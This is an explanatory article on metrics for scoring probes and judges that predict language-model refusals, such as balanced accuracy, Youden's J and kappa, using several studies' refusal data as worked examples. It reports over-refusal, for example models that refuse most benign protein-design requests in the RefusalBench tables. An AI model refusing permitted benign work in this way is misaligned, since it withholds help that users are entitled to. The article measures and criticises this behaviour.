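# Balanced accuracy and AUROC for classifiers that predict model behaviour, and the effect of differing refusal rates

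## What it means to predict a model's behaviour, and how a prediction is scored

Before a language model writes any text, it turns the prompt into a large set of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses these activations to predict a yes-or-no fact about what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse the request. Researchers build probes to learn what information the activations hold and to get warning of a behaviour before it happens.

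When one outcome is rarer than the other, researchers mostly score probes in two ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals that the probe gets right and the share of non-refusals that it gets right. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn refusal a higher score than a randomly drawn non-refusal. Both are easy to compute for a single model but harder to compare between models, because some models refuse far more often than others on the same prompts.

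### Building a probe

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using steps typical of the field.

1. Run the prompt through the model. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B.
2. Record the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. In this model it is a list of 2,048 numbers at each layer.
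3. Let the model answer. Kazei had it pick the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always produces the same answer.
4. Label the answer as a refusal or not. A person or a language model, known as the judge, does this from the text.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the vectors and labels. It gives each number in the vector x a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability of refusal: 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).
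6. Test the result on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

The last token matters because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. The model has also produced no text at that point, so the probe cannot pick up the answer from the opening words of the reply. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, also tried earlier positions. On a reading-comprehension set, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and performance rose sharply close to the final token.

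In step five, a logistic regression with 2,048 weights and only a few hundred training prompts can fit those prompts almost perfectly and learn nothing that carries over to new ones. Kazei therefore first compressed each vector to 16 numbers, keeping the directions along which the training vectors varied most. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) avoided the fitting altogether in *No Answer Needed*, where they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. They averaged the vectors for questions the model got right, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from one average to the other. A new prompt's score is its position along that line.

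Kazei split the prompts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served once as the test set. This procedure is fair if the parts are independent, but here they are not quite. The questions come from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", and Kazei did not keep questions from the same template together, so near-duplicates can appear in both the training and test sets. Kazei points out that this helps a classifier that sees only the question text at least as much as it helps the probe. The overlap therefore doesn't give the probe an unfair advantage over that classifier, but the probe's own scores may still be higher than they would be on new kinds of question.

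A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the coming behaviour, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Kazei added the probe's direction to the activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At high strength, 97% of the new answers opened with typical refusal words, mostly "As", but only 30% were refusals when judged in full. The others went on to give an answer. So this probe seems to detect the model's tendency to open with such words, which usually, though not always, leads to a refusal.

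### Where the label comes from

The label in step four records what a particular model did with the prompt, so the same prompt can have different labels for different models. Kazei asked three small models the same questions and looked at the ones about recent events that each model failed to answer correctly. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the questions it failed, Google's Gemma 2 2B refused 245 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused 475. At least 328 questions must therefore be labelled as refusals for Llama but not for Qwen. For a classifier of harmful prompts, by contrast, the label depends only on the prompt and stays the same when the model changes.

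Models also refuse for different reasons. A model may decline to explain how to build a weapon because it was trained to treat such requests as harmful, or decline to name a prizewinner because it lacks the information. The refusals in Kazei's study are of the second kind, and Kazei did not test whether the probe's direction matches the one other researchers had found for safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds on matched prompts and finds that they share a commitment to refuse, while features specific to each emerge sharply in the final layers. If that holds outside a controlled test set, a late-layer probe trained on only one kind of refusal could do badly on the other.

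Which kind of refusal a test set contains is not always obvious. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses a separate label for generic refusals, where the model declines without giving a clear reason. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) set out to compare refusals based on ignorance with refusals based on principle in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Two AI coders read 60 refusals and agreed that 53 were based on ignorance. They did not agree that any were based on principle, so the comparison could not go ahead.

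A probe also differs from a model that predicts its own behaviour. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four large models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were correct 80.0% of the time for Llama 3.1 405B and 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the other two models in between. Those models wrote the predictions themselves, whereas a probe is an outside classifier that predicts from a model's activations without asking the model anything. Because it needs access to the activations, a probe cannot run on a model that its developer offers only as a service.

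The two methods can give different results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes, trained on trivia questions, predicted correct answers better than the models' own stated confidence did, although neither worked well on school mathematics problems. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that when Opus 5 was asked to write questions that it would itself refuse, few were usable. The paper calls models "poor witnesses to their own refusals". Gondil's high figures suggest that how well a model predicts its own refusals depends a good deal on the task. Judging a request that someone else has written may be easier than inventing one.

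### Counting hits and misses

Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, has 784 factual questions on science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 about events after the model's training data ends. The obscure questions are there to prevent a confound that spoils many such studies. Without them, nearly every question the model fails would be about recent events, and a probe could succeed by detecting recent dates.

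Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies in a separate call, with the right answer supplied. It labelled 235 replies correct, 147 refusals and 402 wrong. When asked for the 27th president of the United States, the model confidently named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft. When asked who starred in the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, it replied that no such film existed as of its knowledge cutoff, which the judge counted as a refusal. All 147 refusals were replies to questions about recent events.

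The probe's task was to separate the 147 refusals from the 402 wrong answers. Kazei left out the 235 correct answers, so the probe predicts only whether the model will decline or make something up, given that it will not get the answer right. Someone running the model on new questions would not know in advance which ones meet that condition.

For every prompt the probe produces a score, here the probability of refusal from step five. To turn scores into predictions, the researcher picks a threshold and predicts refusal for every prompt that scores above it. Logistic regression software uses a probability of 0.5 unless told otherwise. Each prompt then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. These are the counts for the probe at layer 28, where it did best:

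| | Probe predicts refusal | Probe predicts no refusal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model refused | 122 (hits) | 25 (misses) | 147 |
| Model gave a wrong answer | 33 (false alarms) | 369 (correct rejections) | 402 |
| Total | 155 | 394 | 549 |

Refusal is the positive class, the outcome the probe is supposed to detect. Many papers therefore call hits "true positives", misses "false negatives", and so on.

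This table gives four rates. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of refusals that the probe flags, 122 of 147, or 83.0%. Specificity is the share of non-refusals that it does not flag, 369 of 402, or 91.8%. The false positive rate is the share of non-refusals that it flags, 33 of 402, or 8.2%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were refusals, 122 of 155, or 78.7%.

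Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single row of the table, so adding more wrong answers of the same sort to the test set would barely change either. Precision is calculated from a column, which combines both rows. With ten times as many wrong answers and the same false positive rate, the probe would produce 330 false alarms instead of 33, and its precision would fall to 27% even though it was no worse at telling the two classes apart. Plain accuracy also combines the rows. Here it is 491 of 549, or 89.4%, while predicting "wrong answer" every time would score 73.2%.

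All of these figures are for one threshold. If Kazei had set it so low that the probe flagged everything, sensitivity would have been 100%, specificity zero and precision 26.8%, the share of refusals among the 549 prompts. With the threshold above every score, the probe would have flagged nothing, so sensitivity would have been zero and specificity 100%. Between these extremes, raising the threshold can only remove false alarms or lose hits. Some researchers don't choose a threshold. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, kept the raw scores and reported AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the prompts.

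### Probes as early warning

Ashok and May used probes to save computation. If a probe can predict the model's behaviour from the prompt alone, a system can act on the prediction and skip the generation. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear probe on the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32. They included 27 text-classification datasets on which the model normally writes out its reasoning before answering. Using the probe's answer when it was confident cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

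Ashok and May use the probe's prediction only when the probe is confident enough. To set the threshold, they set aside some labelled prompts for calibration and looked for the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on those prompts were right. If the probe's confidence on a new prompt is below that level, the model generates its answer as usual. They measure the outcome by coverage, which is the share of prompts on which the probe makes a prediction, and consistency, which is the share of those predictions that match what the model goes on to do.

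They applied this to refusals of both unanswerable questions and malicious requests. Two of their datasets, KnownUnknown and SelfAware, mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and they prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then decline if a question had no answer. The third, WildJailbreak, mixes malicious and harmless requests, and they prompted the model to refuse the malicious ones. Coverage was just over 15% on KnownUnknown, 44% on SelfAware and 83% on WildJailbreak, and consistency was above 90% on all three.

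Ashok and May's probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would get a two-option multiple-choice question wrong, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had some success with open-ended trivia. Lucky guesses may explain part of the gap, since a model that knows nothing would still get about half of all two-option questions right. Predicting refusals also differs from predicting errors, because the model itself determines whether it refuses, while the correctness of an answer depends on facts that the activations may not contain.

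*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports, in the abstract of its later conference version, that a warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking by 91%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The 91% figure describes the attacks the system stops, but an operator would also want to know how many harmless requests it stops.

Ashok and May chose the confidence level so that about 90% of predictions would be right. A consistency above 90% therefore mainly shows that the calibration carried over to new prompts. Coverage is a better measure of how much the probe could predict. Neither number separates refusals from answers, and the paper's text gives no refusal rate for any of the three sets or for the prompts on which the probe was confident.

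Suppose a probe is confident on 150 prompts out of 1,000, and the model refuses 12 of those 150. If the probe predicts "will answer" every time, it is right on 138 of them, so its consistency is 92% even though it predicts none of the refusals. If the model had refused 75 of the 150, the probe would have needed to predict at least 63 of those refusals to reach 92%.

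## Refusal rates and why plain accuracy cannot be compared across models

A constant guess does well in that example because the model rarely refuses. A model's refusal rate is the share of test prompts it refuses, which statisticians would call the prevalence of refusal. It depends on both the model and the prompt set, so it can change a great deal when either changes.

### How far refusal rates vary

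Besides ConfabQA, Kazei ran the models on samples from two public sets of factual questions. On PopQA, whose questions come from templates filled with facts from Wikidata, Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the questions and Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%. On TriviaQA, Llama refused 31.5% and Qwen refused 1.2%.

Llama and Qwen answered almost the same share of the PopQA questions correctly (16.4% and 15.6%), so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain why Llama refuses more. When it lacks the answer, Llama usually declines, whereas Qwen usually makes one up. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model and refused only 1.6% of the questions. Kazei suspects the difference comes from training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports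 describe nothing like it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without such a stage.

Qwen refuses far more often when the questions are about recent events. Its 147 refusals on ConfabQA were 37.4% of the recent questions it failed, compared with 55.2% for Gemma 2 2B and 97.5% for Llama. Although Gemma refused at a higher rate than Qwen on ConfabQA, it refused at a lower rate on PopQA and TriviaQA, with at most five refusals on each.

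Larger models differ just as much on sensitive requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in 47 groups of three. Within a group the task stays the same and only the target protein changes: a human protein (benign), one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens (dual-use). Each model answered every request five times, and a panel of other language models labelled the replies. These are the refusal rates for eight of the models:

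| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
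| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A Llama model has the lowest refusal rate of the 19 models here, but a smaller Llama model had the highest on Kazei's factual questions, so a model's family is a poor predictor of its refusal rate. Refusal rates can also differ widely between models from the same developer, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and between successive versions, such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the benign requests.

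Refusal rates can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt on a subset of 36 requests. Amazon's Nova Pro had a refusal rate of 0% under three of the wordings and 86.7% under a fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94.4% and 100%. Anthropic's service marked most of the Claude refusals in this test as filtered content, which suggests that a separate filter produced them. A probe might be unable to predict such refusals, because the filter's decision need not leave any trace in the model's activations. Anyone who builds a probe should therefore measure the refusal rate in the same setup that supplies the activations, rather than take it from a published table.

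### Why one refusal rate misranks models

Weidener and colleagues argue that the overall refusal rate is a bad measure of a model's safety because it doesn't show whether the model refuses the right requests. They prefer to subtract the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on dual-use requests. This difference is Youden's J, a standard index in medical testing, with the model treated as a detector of dangerous requests. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, 0.787, although six models refuse more often overall. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate but a J of 0.038, because it refuses nearly everything. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the overall rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, but J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, and Opus 4.7 refused many more benign ones.

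A weakness of J is that someone has to decide which requests a model ought to refuse. The dual-use requests keep a legitimate research framing, so a model that helps with some of them is not clearly making a mistake. When Weidener and colleagues calculated J with 15 openly harmful requests in place of the dual-use ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rose from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini reliably refuses openly harmful requests but mostly helps when the danger lies only in the choice of protein.

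Despite this objection, the overall refusal rate is a poor basis for comparing models. It averages over three kinds of request, which the benchmark happens to contain in equal numbers. GPT-5.5 refuses more benign requests than Opus 4.6 does and fewer dual-use ones, so a test set made up mostly of benign requests would reverse their order even if neither model changed.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

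A probe's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on non-refusals, weighted by how often the model does each. Plain accuracy therefore can't be compared across models with different refusal rates.

Kazei's probe on Qwen3-1.7B had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 91.8%, and refusals made up 26.8% of the prompts. Its accuracy was therefore 0.268 × 0.830 + 0.732 × 0.918, or 89.4%. In general, with r for the refusal rate:

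accuracy = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × specificity

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives this formula for classifiers in general, and *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) derives it for medicine. Grunau and Linn's example is the exercise electrocardiogram, a test for coronary disease that is positive for about 60% of patients who have the disease and negative for about 91% of those who don't. Its accuracy is about 89% in a group where 5% of patients are ill, 76% where half are, and 63% where 90% are. The study that supplied the data reported an accuracy of 71%, which depends on the proportion of ill patients it recruited (227 of 350).

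Grunau and Linn also rearrange the formula to show how accuracy changes with the refusal rate, r. Accuracy equals specificity plus r times sensitivity minus specificity, with the subtraction done first. If a probe is better on non-refusals than on refusals, as Kazei's is, its accuracy falls as the refusal rate rises. Only a probe that does equally well on both has the same accuracy at every refusal rate.

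The formula also gives the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the prompt. One that always predicts "no refusal" has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so its accuracy is 1 − r. One that always predicts "refusal" has an accuracy of r. The larger of these two numbers is the majority-class baseline, which is 50% when the model refuses half the prompts and rises towards 100% as the refusal rate approaches 0% or 100%. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 1% of cases are positive, so a rule that never predicts a positive is 99% accurate. On PopQA, always predicting that Qwen will not refuse would be right 98.3% of the time.

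Suppose Kazei's Qwen probe kept the same sensitivity, specificity and threshold while the refusal rate changed. The second row below is the real result, and the others are calculated from the formula. Three of the calculated rows use refusal rates that Kazei measured on Qwen or Llama.

| Refusal rate | Accuracy of the probe | Majority-class baseline | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
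| 1.7% | 91.6% | 98.3% | −6.7 |
| 26.8% | 89.4% | 73.2% | +16.2 |
| 50.0% | 87.4% | 50.0% | +37.4 |
| 62.9% | 86.3% | 62.9% | +23.4 |
| 91.9% | 83.7% | 91.9% | −8.2 |

The probe distinguishes refusals from wrong answers equally well in every row. Its accuracy is highest at a refusal rate of 1.7%, where always predicting non-refusal would be even more accurate. In practice, a researcher would retrain the probe for each model, and a logistic regression trained mostly on non-refusals tends to predict non-refusal. This tendency is part of why real probes seldom score this far below the baseline of always predicting non-refusal.

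### Three probes on one question set

Kazei trained a separate probe for each of three models to distinguish refusals from wrong answers on ConfabQA. The first three rows below are Kazei's figures, and the last two follow from them.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Majority-class baseline | 73.2% | 53.6% | 91.9% |
| Margin over baseline, in points | 16.2 | 30.3 | 3.9 |
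| Largest possible margin | 26.8 | 46.4 | 8.1 |
| Share of baseline errors removed | 60% | 65% | 48% |

By accuracy the order is Llama, Qwen, Gemma. By margin over the baseline it is exactly the reverse.

The baseline guess also differs between models. For Qwen, the baseline always predicts a wrong answer. For Llama, it always predicts a refusal, because Llama refused about 500 of the 544 questions it failed and answered only 44 wrongly. Gemma's failures split almost evenly, about 286 to 248, and the larger group is probably wrong answers. To beat the baseline, a probe has to pick out refusals from a larger number of wrong answers on Qwen, and find the few questions that the model will attempt on Llama.

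### Subtracting the baseline

The usual fix is to report the margin over the baseline, which exposes a probe that has learned only the more common outcome. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the margin can't exceed 100% minus the baseline. A perfect probe on Llama would gain 8.1 points, about half of what the imperfect Qwen probe gained. Kazei likewise writes that a model's default refusal policy limits how strong a signal its probe can show. Llama's small margin is therefore weak evidence that its refusals are hard to predict. On samples with equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals, its probe beat the baseline by far more.

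Dividing the margin by the largest possible margin gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes, which statisticians call the proportional reduction in error. By this measure the three models are much closer together, at about 60%, 65% and 48%. Llama's figure is also sensitive to a few errors, because the baseline makes only 44 and the probe about 23. Five more probe errors would lower it from 48% to 36%, while five more for Qwen would lower its figure by about three points.

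This share still depends on the refusal rate. When refusals are the rarer outcome, the baseline's errors are all refusals. The probe removes one error for each refusal it catches and adds one for each false alarm, so the share removed is:

sensitivity − false positive rate × (1 − r) / r

The last factor is the number of non-refusals per refusal. For Qwen on ConfabQA it is 2.7, so a false positive rate of 8.2% lowers the share of errors the probe removes by about 22 percentage points. If the model refused only 10% of the prompts, the factor would be 9 and the same probe would remove 9% of the errors. At a refusal rate of 50%, it would remove 75%. When refusals are more common than non-refusals, the two classes swap roles in the formula, and the share of errors removed falls as the refusal rate rises.

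Gemma's probe ranks first on both corrected measures only because Gemma's refusals and wrong answers are so evenly balanced. If the Qwen probe kept its sensitivity and specificity on a set split as evenly as Gemma's, it would be about 87% accurate and would remove more than 70% of the baseline errors, compared with 83.9% and 65% for Gemma's probe.

At low refusal rates, the share of errors removed can be negative even for a useful probe. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 1,000 prompts, and a probe flags 40 prompts, 16 of which are refusals. The probe has found 80% of the refusals by flagging 4% of the prompts, which would help someone who wanted to review likely refusals by hand. But it makes 28 errors (24 false alarms and 4 missed refusals), while always predicting "no refusal" makes 20.

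Cohen's kappa is a more elaborate correction. It subtracts the agreement expected if the probe made the same number of refusal predictions at random, instead of subtracting the majority-class baseline. It then rescales the result so that a perfect score is 1. The Qwen probe's counts give a kappa of 0.74. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a refusal rate of 1.7%, kappa would be 0.23.

Baygin and colleagues checked 22 such measures by keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed while cutting the share of positive cases from 10% to 1%. Half of the measures changed, including accuracy, precision and kappa, and the other half, including balanced accuracy, stayed the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls this stability prevalence invariance and links it to comparisons across data sets. If two data sets differ in no important way except how common each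 class is, a higher score on an invariant measure means a better classifier, while higher accuracy may only mean that the classes are less balanced.

A reader cannot calculate a measure such as balanced accuracy from a published accuracy, even if the refusal rate is known. Llama's probe made about 23 errors on roughly 500 refusals and 44 wrong answers. If all the errors were wrong answers classified as refusals, the probe caught every refusal but recognised only 48% of the wrong answers. If they were all missed refusals, it recognised every wrong answer and caught 95% of the refusals. Accuracy is 95.8% in both cases, so a reader would need the four cells of the confusion matrix, which Kazei prints for Qwen, to distinguish them.

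## Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy would distinguish those two possibilities. It is the mean of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Llama's probe would have a balanced accuracy of 0.74 if it correctly classified every refusal but only 48% of the wrong answers, and 0.98 if it correctly classified every wrong answer and 95% of the refusals.

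The probe on Qwen3-1.7B has a sensitivity of 0.830 and a specificity of 0.918, so its balanced accuracy is 0.874, slightly below its plain accuracy of 0.894. Kazei cites the balanced accuracy as evidence that the probe does not predict "wrong answer" by default.

Youden's J, which Weidener and colleagues used to score whole models, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It equals twice balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures rank any set of classifiers identically. For the Qwen probe, J is 0.748.

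### The same baseline for every model

A classifier that always makes the same prediction gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its J is zero, whatever the refusal rate. Random guessing gives about the same result. For example, a classifier that flags 30% of prompts at random will flag about 30% of the refusals and leave about 70% of the non-refusals unflagged, which averages to 0.5. The majority-class baseline for plain accuracy was 73.2% on Qwen and 91.9% on Llama, but for balanced accuracy it is 0.5 on both.

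Balanced accuracy is also what plain accuracy would be on a test set that was half refusals, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Setting r to one half in the formula for accuracy gives the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Reweighting Kazei's counts gives the same result. If each of the 147 refusals has a weight of 402/147, or about 2.7, together they weigh as much as the 402 wrong answers. The 122 hits then count as 334, and the probe is right on 703 of 804, or 87.4%. Whether sensitivity and specificity would stay the same at another refusal rate depends on why the rate changed.

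The extra weight on the rarer class makes balanced accuracy sensitive to a few prompts. One more missed refusal would lower the Qwen probe's balanced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points, and one more false alarm would lower it by 0.12. Gemma 2 2B refused at most five questions on PopQA, so classifying a single refusal differently would change a probe's balanced accuracy by at least ten percentage points. If a model refuses nothing in the test set, sensitivity is zero divided by zero, so balanced accuracy is undefined.

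With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of the classifier's accuracy on each class. A probe that sorted Qwen's replies into correct answers, refusals and wrong answers would have a baseline of one third.

### Tornadoes, diseases and classifiers

The measure is older than machine learning. In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Service published a set of tornado forecasts, and *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) recounts the argument that followed. Finley made 934 forecasts that April. He predicted 11 of the 14 cases in which tornadoes occurred and raised 14 false alarms. He reported that 98.2% of his forecasts were right, but never predicting a tornado would have been right 98.5% of the time. A letter to *Science* signed "G" made the same complaint about his March results, where an "ignoramus" who always predicted no tornado would have scored 95%.

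The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce offered a replacement in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He imagined that the forecasts came from two witnesses. One is infallible and answers a share i of the questions. The other is ignorant and answers the rest, saying "tornado" a share j of the time whatever the weather. Then:

share of tornadoes predicted = i + (1 − i) × j

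share of non-tornadoes wrongly predicted = (1 − i) × j

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, so i is J, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For Finley's April forecasts, J is 11/14 − 14/920, or 0.77. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR, gives a J of only 0.52 for all 2,803 of his forecasts, although 96.6% of them were right.

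Peirce's interpretation also applies to probes. The Qwen probe makes errors at the same rates as someone who knows the answer for 74.8% of the prompts and guesses on the rest, saying "refusal" about a third of the time. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, simulated a similar case in which students copy a quarter, half or three quarters of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. J equalled the share copied, regardless of how many of the right answers were "yes" or how often the students guessed "yes".

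W. J. Youden proposed the same formula for medical tests in 1950, and wanted an index that did not depend on how many healthy and ill people a study recruited. Machine learning researchers had used balanced accuracy for some time before Brodersen and colleagues set out its advantages over plain accuracy in *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010). Meteorologists call Youden's J the Peirce skill score or the true skill statistic, and it is called informedness in some machine learning papers.

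### Choosing a judge

A recent argument for balanced accuracy concerns the judges that label responses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, written mostly at Meta, argue that it is the right measure for choosing one. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Researchers use judges to compare models by how often they do something, such as refuse a request or break a safety rule.
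2. A judge is good for this purpose if differences between the measured rates reflect differences between the true rates.
3. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate on every model.
4. The measured difference between two models is then J times the true difference.
5. Researchers should therefore choose the judge with the highest J, which is also the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

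The fourth step follows from the way a judge produces a measured rate. If a model truly refuses a share x of requests, the judge labels as refusals most of the true ones and some of the others:

measured rate = sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

The measured refusal rate equals the judge's false positive rate plus J times the true refusal rate, x. When two models are compared, the false positive rate cancels, so the measured difference is J times the true difference. For example, if two models refuse 10% and 30% of requests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, then J is 0.7 and the measured rates are 27% and 41%. Both are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 14.

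The third step is the most likely to fail in practice. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used as a judge may favour responses from itself or from related models. Its error rates would then differ between the compared models, so the false positive rates would no longer cancel, and the comparison would be distorted even if the judge's balanced accuracy were high.

Collot and colleagues also list properties that a measure for judges should have. Its value should not depend on the mix of classes in the golden set, a collection of responses with trusted labels, or on which class the researcher calls positive. It should also reflect how well the judge recognises negative cases as well as positive ones. F1, a popular alternative, has none of these properties. It is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which works out as:

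F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 formula omits correct rejections. The Qwen probe's F1 is 0.81, but it would be 0.93 if Kazei had called wrong answers the positive class. With ten times as many wrong answers and the same false positive rate, 0.81 would drop to 0.41. A constant guess can also get a high F1. On the questions that Llama failed, always predicting refusal would score 0.96. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, rewrites F1 in terms of sensitivity and specificity, and the formula still contains the number of negatives per positive. Macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, does not depend on which class is positive, but it still depends on the class mix. With ten times as many wrong answers, the Qwen probe's macro-F1 would fall from 0.87 to 0.68.

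### Two cases and a simulation

Collot and colleagues illustrate the argument with two pairs of judges, each scored on a golden set of 1,000 responses. The first pair looks for safety violations, and the second checks whether responses follow a required format. The figures below come from their counts.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
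| Positive cases | 83 | 83 | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge A in both cases because it has the higher balanced accuracy, although judge B has the higher plain accuracy. Neither judge performs well in the second case, since each misses at least three quarters of the positives.

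They then simulated 100,000 comparisons. Each had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose sensitivity and false positive rate were random numbers between 0 and 1. The best judge in each comparison was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Collot and colleagues checked how often the judge with the top score on each measure was also the best one:

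| Measure used to choose the judge | Best judge chosen | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy lost the least across different golden set sizes and numbers of responses per model, and its advantage over accuracy grew when positive cases were rare. This is good evidence against choosing judges by accuracy or F1. But because the simulated judges are drawn at random, half of them are worse than chance, flagging harmless responses more often than violations. A metric therefore does well in the simulation partly by ruling out judges that no researcher would seriously consider. Researchers more often have to choose between two decent judges that make different kinds of errors, as in the first case.

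### The signal and the noise

J determines how large a measured difference a given true difference produces. Whether a researcher can detect that measured difference in a finite sample also depends on the noise in the judged labels. Each label is either 0 or 1, so if the judge flags a share q of responses, the standard deviation of one label is √(q × (1 − q)). For two models with similar rates and a fixed number of responses from each, the chance of ranking them correctly rises with J divided by this standard deviation.

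In the second case, judge A flags 70 of the 1,000 responses and judge B flags 40. The standard deviations are 0.255 and 0.196, and the ratios are:

judge A: 0.225 / 0.255 = 0.88

judge B: 0.200 / 0.196 = 1.02

Judge B, which Collot and colleagues reject, is better at detecting a difference between models with rates near 20%. Judge A catches ten more true cases than B but also raises 20 false alarms, which add noise.

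Suppose the true rates of two models are 15% and 25%, and a researcher wants the measured difference to be twice its standard error. The researcher needs about 1,030 responses from each model with judge A, but only about 770 with judge B. Judge B remains better until the rates pass roughly 60%, which covers the whole range of rates in the simulation.

The first case is nearly a tie. Judge A has a ratio of 1.55 and judge B 1.53, although their balanced accuracies differ by six points. If the models being compared had violation rates near 2%, judge B would be slightly ahead (1.76 to 1.69), and if the rates were near 30%, judge A would be clearly ahead (1.31 to 1.18). Which judge is better therefore depends on how common the behaviour is in the models, which balanced accuracy leaves out by design.

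With very large samples, the noise becomes negligible and either judge will order the models correctly. A higher J then keeps the measured gap closer to the true one, but a researcher who knows J can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by J. In the second case, dividing judge A's measured gap of 2.25 points by 0.225 gives the true 10 points. A higher J still helps against errors that don't average out, such as a judge being slightly stricter with one model than another, because the same distortion is smaller relative to the signal.

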